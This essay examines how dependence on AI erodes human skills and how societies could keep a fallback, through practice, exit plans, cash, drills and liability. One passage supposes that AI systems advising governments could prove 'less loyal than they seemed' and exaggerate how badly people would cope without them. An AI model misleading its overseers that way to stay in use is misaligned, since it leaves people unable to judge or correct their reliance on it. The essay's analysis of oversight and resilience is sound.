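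Researchers could look for a threshold in K by giving similar groups AI systems of different quality for several months and then testing everyone without AI. A sudden drop in scores between two neighbouring quality levels would support Park and colleagues, while a steady decline would count against them.

Frigerio and colleagues want records of how long people keep using AI or working alone before they switch, and tests of their unaided skill. If a skill halves after three months without practice, and people typically work one way for six months before switching, their model predicts that the average gap in unaided skill between people now working alone and people now using AI will be about 58 per cent of the skill that AI use can erode. A much smaller gap would be evidence against the model.

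Researchers would also have to measure how much less effort people make once AI gives them an answer. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses an economic model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which society's shared knowledge collapses only if people cut their effort sharply. If curiosity or professional rules keep people working things out for themselves, a collapse is unlikely.

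Tests of individuals can't detect a trap that depends on what other people do. To detect one, researchers would have to get whole teams to give up AI for long enough to relearn their work, then let them choose whether to go back to it. If most of a team went back even though they could now do the work as well without AI, something other than lost skill would be keeping them dependent.

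## Would anyone choose to go back, and would AI help or hinder them?

People who could relearn their work may never try to, because whoever gives up AI first is at a disadvantage while everyone else keeps using it. A government can make everyone go back together, but it may still have the legal power to do so after it has lost the practical ability. AI could make going back much easier, as long as people can still trust it.

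### Who would go first?

Suppose three insurers each charge £500 for a policy, and replacing their AI with human clerks would add £40 to the cost of each policy. An insurer that switches back to clerks alone can charge £540 and lose customers, or keep charging £500 and earn £40 less on every policy. If a law made all three switch back, they could all charge £540 without losing customers to each other. Some customers might think £40 a fair price for an insurer that can still pay claims when its AI fails. But the law would achieve little if a foreign insurer could keep selling policies for £500.

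A firm can go back to human work on its own if enough customers will pay extra for it. Quartz watches destroyed about two thirds of the jobs in Swiss watchmaking in the 1970s and 1980s. The industry recovered partly by selling mechanical watches as luxuries, which now bring in most of its export earnings. A luxury market can keep a skill alive, but a few clerks serving rich customers couldn't settle everyone's claims.

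AI developers have a similar problem. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a developer that slows down for safety takes the loss itself, while the benefits go to society at large. Yet Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. So rivals can at least agree in public, but it is much easier for four companies to slow down work on their next models than for thousands of hospitals and firms to give up models they already use.

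The people with the most reason to go back often don't have the power to make that decision. A patient may want a human doctor, for example, but the hospital's board decides whether to employ one. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, who judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to the risks of AI, and developers and governments most responsible for addressing those risks. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

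### What the experts expected

One of the 24 risks in the survey was loss of human agency. The survey defines this as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce their control, which may leave them feeling disempowered, unable to shape their lives or mentally weakened.

Between September and November 2025, the experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy. Even assuming that companies and governments took pragmatic precautions, the average estimate was at least 5 per cent for every risk and above 10 per cent for five of them. The estimate for loss of agency was between 5 and 10 per cent, since it wasn't among those five.

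That is a high probability for a catastrophe within five years, and it may well be too high. The experts rated only risks they knew well, which may be the ones that worry them most. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. On the other hand, a five-year horizon leaves out a loss that takes twenty years, and the scale suits sudden attacks better than slow social change. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth when the experts picked their top three concerns, so the scale may have missed some of their concerns about it. The survey also had no question about whether people could regain their agency after losing it.

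### Power on paper

Suppose a health minister has the legal power to switch off an AI system that sets drug doses in every hospital. If she used it in the first year, doctors would take over and some operations would start late. Ten years later, her officials warn that switching the system off would close half the wards. She still has the power, but using it would now do more harm than tolerating a fairly serious fault. The supplier knows this, so it has little reason to fear that she will switch the system off.

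Governments have had this problem with banks, which they can legally allow to fail. The US government let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt on 15 September 2008. Panic followed, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion.

In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the opening post of an OpenAI blog, Ball (2026) quotes James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" could hold back "the encroaching spirit of power". Madison wanted each branch of government to have the means to resist the others, as well as a written right to do so. By the same reasoning, the minister would need doctors who can still calculate doses.

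A proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has the same difficulty. On 30 November 2026 he called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 countries, which produce about 85 per cent of the world's output, to reach a deal in 2027. Such a deal could ease each country's fear of falling behind the others. But a country could comply on paper by letting a minister switch off any AI system, even if nobody could do the system's work afterwards.

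Governments may well need to use such powers. Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

A government would also have to know which system to stop. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". Few people understand the whole financial system now, but regulators can find someone who understands each part. They would be in a much worse position if only AI understood those parts.

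### How AI could help people leave it

AI could speed up a return by teaching people to work without it. When the invented claims office gave up AI after five years, each experienced clerk could train only three people at a time, so the office needed 21 months to return to full strength. If an AI tutor let each clerk train ten, 50 people would finish training by month nine and the remaining 45 by month 15. The backlog would be 225,000 claims instead of 291,000. The tutor would have to make trainees do the thinking themselves, as the version that gave hints did in the Turkish school trial.

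If the office chose to stop using the AI, it might even avoid a backlog, because the AI could keep settling claims until the clerks were ready to take over.

AI could also record how the work is done, by interviewing experienced clerks before they retire or searching thousands of old files for the rules behind past decisions. The Finnish accountants did this sort of reconstruction by hand. But AI might miss something nobody knew was important, like the impurity in Fogbank.

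For simple claims, AI could write an ordinary program that applies fixed rules. Staff could read and test the program, then run it without any AI. AI may be less useful for bigger, more open-ended changes, such as reorganising a hospital so that people can run it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers by leading AI agents.

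Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make users less dependent on any single supplier. A firm that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the developer raises its prices or goes bankrupt, though the firm needs computers, owned or rented, and people to maintain the system.

### When AI is what people want to leave

Switching to a rival model is a good way to deal with a bad supplier, but it doesn't return any work to people. Some other kinds of help remain useful after the AI is no longer available.

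| Help from AI | If people want to do without AI | If people can't trust AI |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Useful until they have learned the work | Useful where teachers can check the lessons |
| Written procedures | Still useful afterwards | Need checking, especially recent ones |
| Ordinary software | Still useful if staff can maintain it | Needs thorough testing |
| A rival or downloaded model | Can do the work during the changeover | Useful only if it doesn't share the fault |
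| The existing AI | Can do the work during the changeover | May do harm for as long as it runs |

AI also hinders people who want to do without it. Trainees may use it even when they shouldn't, as many programmers did in Shen and Tamkin's pilot. And as AI improves, people give up more by going back to working without it.

The hardest case is when people need to stop using AI because its advice has become untrustworthy. A contribution published by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, warns that AI systems that grow food and advise governments "might turn out to be less loyal than they seemed". Such a system might exaggerate how badly people would cope without it. This is speculation about future AI, but an ordinary fault could mislead people in the same way.

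A second opinion helps only if it is independent. Suppose an AI model is wrong one time in ten about whether staff are ready to take over. If a second model is wrong equally often but independently, both will be wrong only one time in a hundred. But if both learned the same mistake from the same data, the second won't catch it.

People might also need AI to repair AI. Anthropic said its model Claude already wrote over 90 per cent of the company's codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Engineers who had stopped trusting Claude would have to examine a lot of code it had written.

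### Is it just specialisation?

Even if people could go back, they might have no good reason to. In 1776 Adam Smith described a pin factory where ten workers divided the steps among themselves and made about 48,000 pins a day. Smith thought that each of them working alone might not have made 20 a day. The workers depended on one another completely, and ending that dependence would have made them much poorer. A society that insisted on keeping every old skill would also be poor. A patient who depends on AI for a diagnosis may be no worse off than one who depends on a radiologist.

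*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same broad class as electricity and the internet, which changed the world but are still "normal" technologies. Kapoor and colleagues now warn against preserving the status quo for its own sake, citing people who resist self-driving cars even though these are safer than human drivers. But they still think dependence can be harmful. They want society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, to become central to managing the risks of AI.

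They also expect the pace of social change to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. That would give people more time to notice that they were losing a fallback, but it would also make going back slow.

The comparison with specialisation works well as long as people depend on each other. If AI did nearly all the work, most people might have nothing to offer in return, unless they owned part of the AI. Smith also feared that people who spent their lives on a few simple operations would lose the habit of thinking, and he wanted the public to help pay for their schooling.

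### Should better decision-makers decide?

The case for handing decisions to AI is strongest when human mistakes harm people other than those who make them. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. If AI drivers prevented 80 per cent of these deaths, returning to human driving would cause almost a million more deaths a year, many of them among pedestrians. People may accept worse results for themselves to make their own choices, but that hardly entitles them to endanger others.

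In November 2026 this reasoning led to a public quarrel. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand over authority to superintelligent AI. Mills quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over", but reported that Amodei also expected many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

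Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier that month called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He opposes letting it govern society, which he distinguished from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios stood by its original report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

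Mills's account of opinion inside Anthropic relies on unnamed people, so outsiders can't tell how common these views are. All three companies also sell AI that takes over human work, whatever their leaders say about control.

Some people in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a big AI lab who said that rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome" but could see no alternative. Dean Ball of OpenAI calls this attitude a "silent consensus", and said in a lecture that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Inevitability is a much weaker argument than the one about road deaths. Believing in it could also be self-fulfilling, since people who expect to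 lose control have little reason to maintain a fallback.

Amodei usefully distinguishes governing from completing a task, but many tasks can add up to governing. An AI that decides one benefit claim has completed a task. If it decides every claim and no official still knows how to decide them, it has a great deal of power over poor people's lives, even though parliament writes the rules.

### Keeping the power to take decisions back

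In 1945 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that the main question in politics was how people could remove bad rulers without violence, rather than who should rule. Voters put up with slow and sometimes foolish governments partly because they can replace them. Being able to replace an AI also matters, even if its record is excellent, because an update might make it worse or people might change their minds about what they want.

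Suppose an AI allocates donated organs so as to save the most years of life, and a later generation thinks this unfair to older patients. If nobody else could run the system, that generation would need the cooperation of the AI and its supplier to change it. They could insist on the change if people had kept the ability to allocate organs themselves.

Amodei's reply to Axios supports this view. He said society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, and compared rule by AI to autocracy, which might also make decisions faster. Teslo likewise objects that even optimistic visions of the future leave people little room to determine their own lives.

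People already give up some control in return for better decisions, so saying they should never do so is too strong. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, because politicians were tempted to cut them before elections. Parliament can reverse this by passing a law, and plenty of economists outside the bank could do the job. People could hand many decisions to AI on similar terms.

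Such terms are harder to keep when people can maintain a skill only by doing a job worse than AI would. A few thousand people could keep up their driving on closed tracks without endangering anyone else. Surgeons can practise on simulators, but they probably also need real patients, and if AI operated better, some of those patients would be worse off.

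## What keeps a return possible, and at what price?

People can preserve their ability to return to working without AI by regularly doing some of the work themselves, even where AI does it better or more cheaply. They also need tools that work without the AI, a way to leave its supplier, and tests that show whether these measures would work together. Airlines have tried for more than a decade to keep pilots in practice, and their experience suggests that advice alone isn't enough.

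### Advice to fly by hand

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), because flight data showed that pilots were making more errors when flying manually. It encouraged airlines to let pilots practise when their workload was low. A second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), suggested that pilots sometimes fly a whole departure and arrival by hand. Both alerts were voluntary, and the second advised against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless airlines had scientific evidence for them.

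Three years after the first alert, the FAA didn't know whether pilots were flying manually more often, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Of the nine airlines the office's auditors visited, two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. One examiner said that during tests most pilots turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid mistakes. The FAA later planned to survey airlines about the 2017 alert because it had no other source of information, but it doesn't seem to have published the results.

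Airlines still differ widely in how much manual flying they allow. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, reports that some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. In a survey of about twenty airlines, described in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), 30 per cent admitted they knew little about their pilots' manual skills. Some respondents said pilots avoid practising because monitoring software records their deviations, and that inexperienced pilots practise less than experienced ones.

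Nobody can therefore tell whether the advice improved pilots' skills, but practice itself probably helps. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than the time since flight school. Since 2019, the FAA has gone beyond advice by requiring American airlines to train pilots in manually flown departures and arrivals, though only in simulators.

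### How much practice would be enough?

For most jobs, nobody knows how much unaided work people need to stay competent. American radiologists who read mammograms must read at least 960 every two years, while Britain's screening programme has expected at least 5,000 a year, about ten times the American rate. Neither rule requires radiologists to read any without AI. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe a more demanding rule for American nuclear reactor operators. Operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and those who fall short need 40 hours under supervision before they can resume. All operators also take an operating test every year.

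Some proposals would have people who use AI at work regularly practice without it. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a European position paper, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice for doctors, and *HAIF* (2026), a framework for office teams, schedules tasks that people must do alone. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) mentions employers that make workers handle a minimum number of cases before they get access to AI. The right amount of practice is still a guess, because Park and colleagues' simulations of required practice didn't represent any particular job.

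The pilots in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) lost judgement sooner than manual skill. If surgeons do too, they need to practise choosing the operation more than performing it.

The invented claims office cut its clerks from 100 to ten when it bought the AI. Suppose it had paid the other 90 to come back and settle claims for seven days a quarter, as often as the reactor operators. A quarter has 63 working days, so this would cost as much as ten more full-time clerks. The office would pay 20 salaries instead of ten, far fewer than the original 100. If it had to give up the AI after five years and all 90 could return within a month, the backlog would be 18,000 claims instead of 291,000, provided the ten checkers had kept in practice too. The office could also have the AI decide the same claims as the reservists and compare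 the results, which might show that the AI had got worse without anyone noticing.

The weak point is that 90 people with other jobs might not come back. Much of rural Britain relies on part-time firefighters who leave their main job when a call comes in, and fire services struggle to recruit enough of them.

### Plans for leaving a supplier

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and most other financial firms to plan for leaving technology suppliers whose services support critical or important functions. A firm must document its exit plan, and test and review it periodically. It has to identify alternatives and be able to move the service and its data to another supplier, or back in-house, without disrupting its business or harming its customers. Its contract must also require the old supplier to keep the service running during a transition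 period.

This duty gives a bank some protection against a supplier that goes bankrupt or raises its prices. But the bank can meet the duty by naming another AI company. Such a plan would be useless if a court ruled that people must decide on loans again, and the act doesn't require the bank to keep anyone who can assess a loan.

The plan may not even work for changing supplier. If one AI company serves 60 banks and its only serious rival serves 20, the rival would need to serve four times as many banks as it does now if the first company failed. Each bank's plan might look sound by itself, and banks can't see each other's plans, but supervisors can. In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors designated 19 technology companies as critical, which puts them under direct oversight. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For a few essential services, supervisors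 could also require that at least one alternative in the plan work without AI.

### Keeping cash usable

Cash can stop being a useful alternative to electronic payment without anyone banning it. Norwegians use it for only a few per cent of their payments in shops, and many shops had stopped accepting it. The government feared that cash would be no help in a power cut or cyberattack if people had already stopped using it. Since October 2024, Norwegian shops have had to accept it for most purchases. In Sweden, a law has required the largest banks since 2021 to provide places to withdraw and deposit cash, but it doesn't require shops to accept it. Banks and shops have to keep handling cash for a small number of users, and they pass the cost on to everyone.

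A fallback works only if it doesn't depend on the part that has failed. When a power cut across Spain and Portugal disabled card terminals in April 2025, people could still pay with cash. Cash didn't help in July 2021, when ransomware disabled the tills of the Swedish supermarket chain Coop, which closed most of its roughly 800 shops. Similarly, a hospital's blank paper drug charts won't help much in a computer failure if each patient's medicines are listed only on the computer.

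Customers who pay in cash keep the cash system working for everyone else, and a right to a human decision could preserve skills in the same way. If 5 per cent of the claims office's customers asked for a human clerk, their 1,000 claims a month would be enough to keep five clerks in full-time practice.

### Switching the system off on purpose

In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted a live database. The company then discovered that none of its five ways of backing up or copying data was working properly. It recovered most of the data only because someone had happened to make a copy six hours earlier.

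Managers should assume that a fallback doesn't exist until they have tested it. An untested one might work, but managers who count on it may dismiss staff or take on risks they would otherwise avoid. Netflix tests its systems with a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to fix whatever breaks.

A hospital can't switch off its AI at random, but it could switch it off in one department for an announced day. Gan and Gan suggest a safer test, planting known errors among already checked cases and counting how many the staff find without AI. The testers also have to count false alarms, since a person who rejected every case would catch every error. Some of the cases should be unfamiliar, because an AI may fail just when the work has changed.

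A one-day drill can't show how long people could carry on without AI. Suppose a ward needs the equivalent of ten nurses who can calculate drug doses. It loses a tenth of this capability each month as people leave or get out of practice, and it can't get any newly trained nurses for four months. By Gan and Gan's arithmetic, it would have to start with about 14 to have ten in the fourth month. It could start with fewer if doing the work without AI kept the nurses in practice. Training people only once the AI fails wouldn't help during those four months.

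### What the EU's AI Act takes for granted

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include marking exams, sorting job applications and deciding who can get credit. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, override its decisions and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

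None of these rules apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published a law postponing them, according to the law firm Cooley. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products such as medical devices, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies.

Gan and Gan point out that the act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should check that they could manage without it. A bank might appoint an experienced loan officer in 2028 and have her approve the AI's decisions for ten years. She would still have a button to stop the system, but she might no longer be able to assess a loan herself. An annual test without AI, like the one for reactor operators, would show whether she could. The act's list of high-risk uses also leaves out a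 lot of work that people may want to take back, such as settling car insurance claims.

### Measuring how much influence people have left

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to monitor human influence directly. Their economic indicators include AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much popular content AI creates and how common close relationships with AI are. For politics, they suggest tracking the use of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and the complexity of new laws, which indicates whether people can still understand them.

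Some of these would be hard to interpret. A board that approves whatever its AI recommends still formally makes every decision. Laws were also getting longer and more complicated well before AI could write them.

Researchers have since built some narrower measures, including the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations and Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks what people use Claude for. Both cover only one company's users. According to the index, the share of conversations in which users simply handed over a task rose from 27 to 39 per cent in roughly the first eight months of 2025.

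Even a complete set of these indicators wouldn't show whether people could go back. AI might produce half of a country's GDP while its doctors kept up their skills, or very little of it while nobody could run the payment system by hand. A government would also need to know, for each essential service, how many people had recently passed a test without AI and how long they could keep the service going. It might have to keep some of the answers secret, since an attacker could use them to decide where to strike.

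### What a fallback costs

The better the AI, the harder it is to justify paying for a fallback. Gan and Gan model an organisation in which people and an automated checker look for errors together. With the weakest of three checkers, they catch 86.8 per cent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 per cent when it first fails. With the best checker, they catch 99.3 per cent while it works but only 21.5 per cent when it first fails, because the organisation no longer gives people any routine practice. Even though its managers bear the full loss from every missed error, they find that practice isn't worth paying for.

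If the organisation kept enough skill to catch at least half the errors during a failure, its total costs with the best checker, including the harm from missed errors, would rise by about 15 per cent. It would still keep almost four fifths of what it saved by replacing the middle checker with the best one. These numbers come from a model, and real costs could be very different. But they illustrate that an organisation can afford a fallback even when it has no financial reason to keep one.

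A fallback also costs less if people accept worse service during a failure. With the best checker, staff in the model would catch 21.5 per cent of errors if they raised false alarms on 5 per cent of sound cases, and 50.6 per cent if they raised them on 20 per cent. For a few months, an insurer could pay small claims without checking them, and a hospital could postpone whatever can safely wait.

Patients may be harmed when doctors practise without AI. If a doctor working alone misses five cancers in every 1,000 scans and the AI misses two, reading a tenth of the scans without AI would add 0.3 missed cancers per 1,000 scans. In diagnosis, the doctor can avoid this by writing down her own conclusion before she sees the AI's, so she gets the practice and the patient still gets both opinions. This takes more of her time, and hospitals would have to stop her from waiting for the AI's answer. She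 could also practise on old scans for which the diagnosis is already known. Neither method works as well for surgery, because a surgeon can't operate first and then have a better robot repeat the operation. For some operations it may be right to let the human skill fade, especially if patients could safely wait until the robot is working again.

### Who could be made to pay?

A firm that pays for a fallback when its competitors don't has higher costs than they do, so the fallback is an obvious thing to cut. Managers may cut it without noticing, as in Shelby's example of the contact centre that gets few calls.

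Making firms liable for the harm they cause would give them a reason to stay able to catch errors. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation with the middle checker catches 50 per cent of errors at the start of a failure if it bears all the harm, but only 23 per cent if it bears 30 per cent of the harm. Liability works less well when the damage is larger than the firm can pay, or when nobody can prove who caused it.

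Workers could pay for their own practice by accepting lower wages. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that they would have to do so for skills they can take to another employer, because a firm can't be sure of getting its money back. Singh and colleagues find that firms may still invest in such skills if workers strongly prefer jobs in which they learn. But the firms then have more reason to invest in workers who are already highly skilled than in beginners.

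A levy on all employers would also make firms contribute when they hire workers whom other firms trained. Since 2017, Britain has charged employers 0.5 per cent of their payroll above £3 million to fund apprenticeships. However, an insurer would pay less under a payroll levy after it dismissed its clerks. A levy on the amount of work AI does would avoid this. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing revenue from AI, partly to subsidise human participation in important sectors.

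Governments could also require every hospital or insurer to keep the same minimum fallback, so that none could undercut the others by dropping it. Customers would then pay higher prices. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value such rules sacrifice, the harder companies will try to get around them, and they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. That is a good reason to keep the required minimum small and to concentrate on services whose failure would harm people within days and where outside help might not arrive.

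In Switzerland, companies hold emergency stocks of food, fuel and medicine, the government inspects them, and consumers cover most of the cost through slightly higher prices, a little over ten francs per person a year. Keeping human skills in reserve would probably cost more, because stored rice only needs a dry warehouse, while people have to use a skill to keep it.
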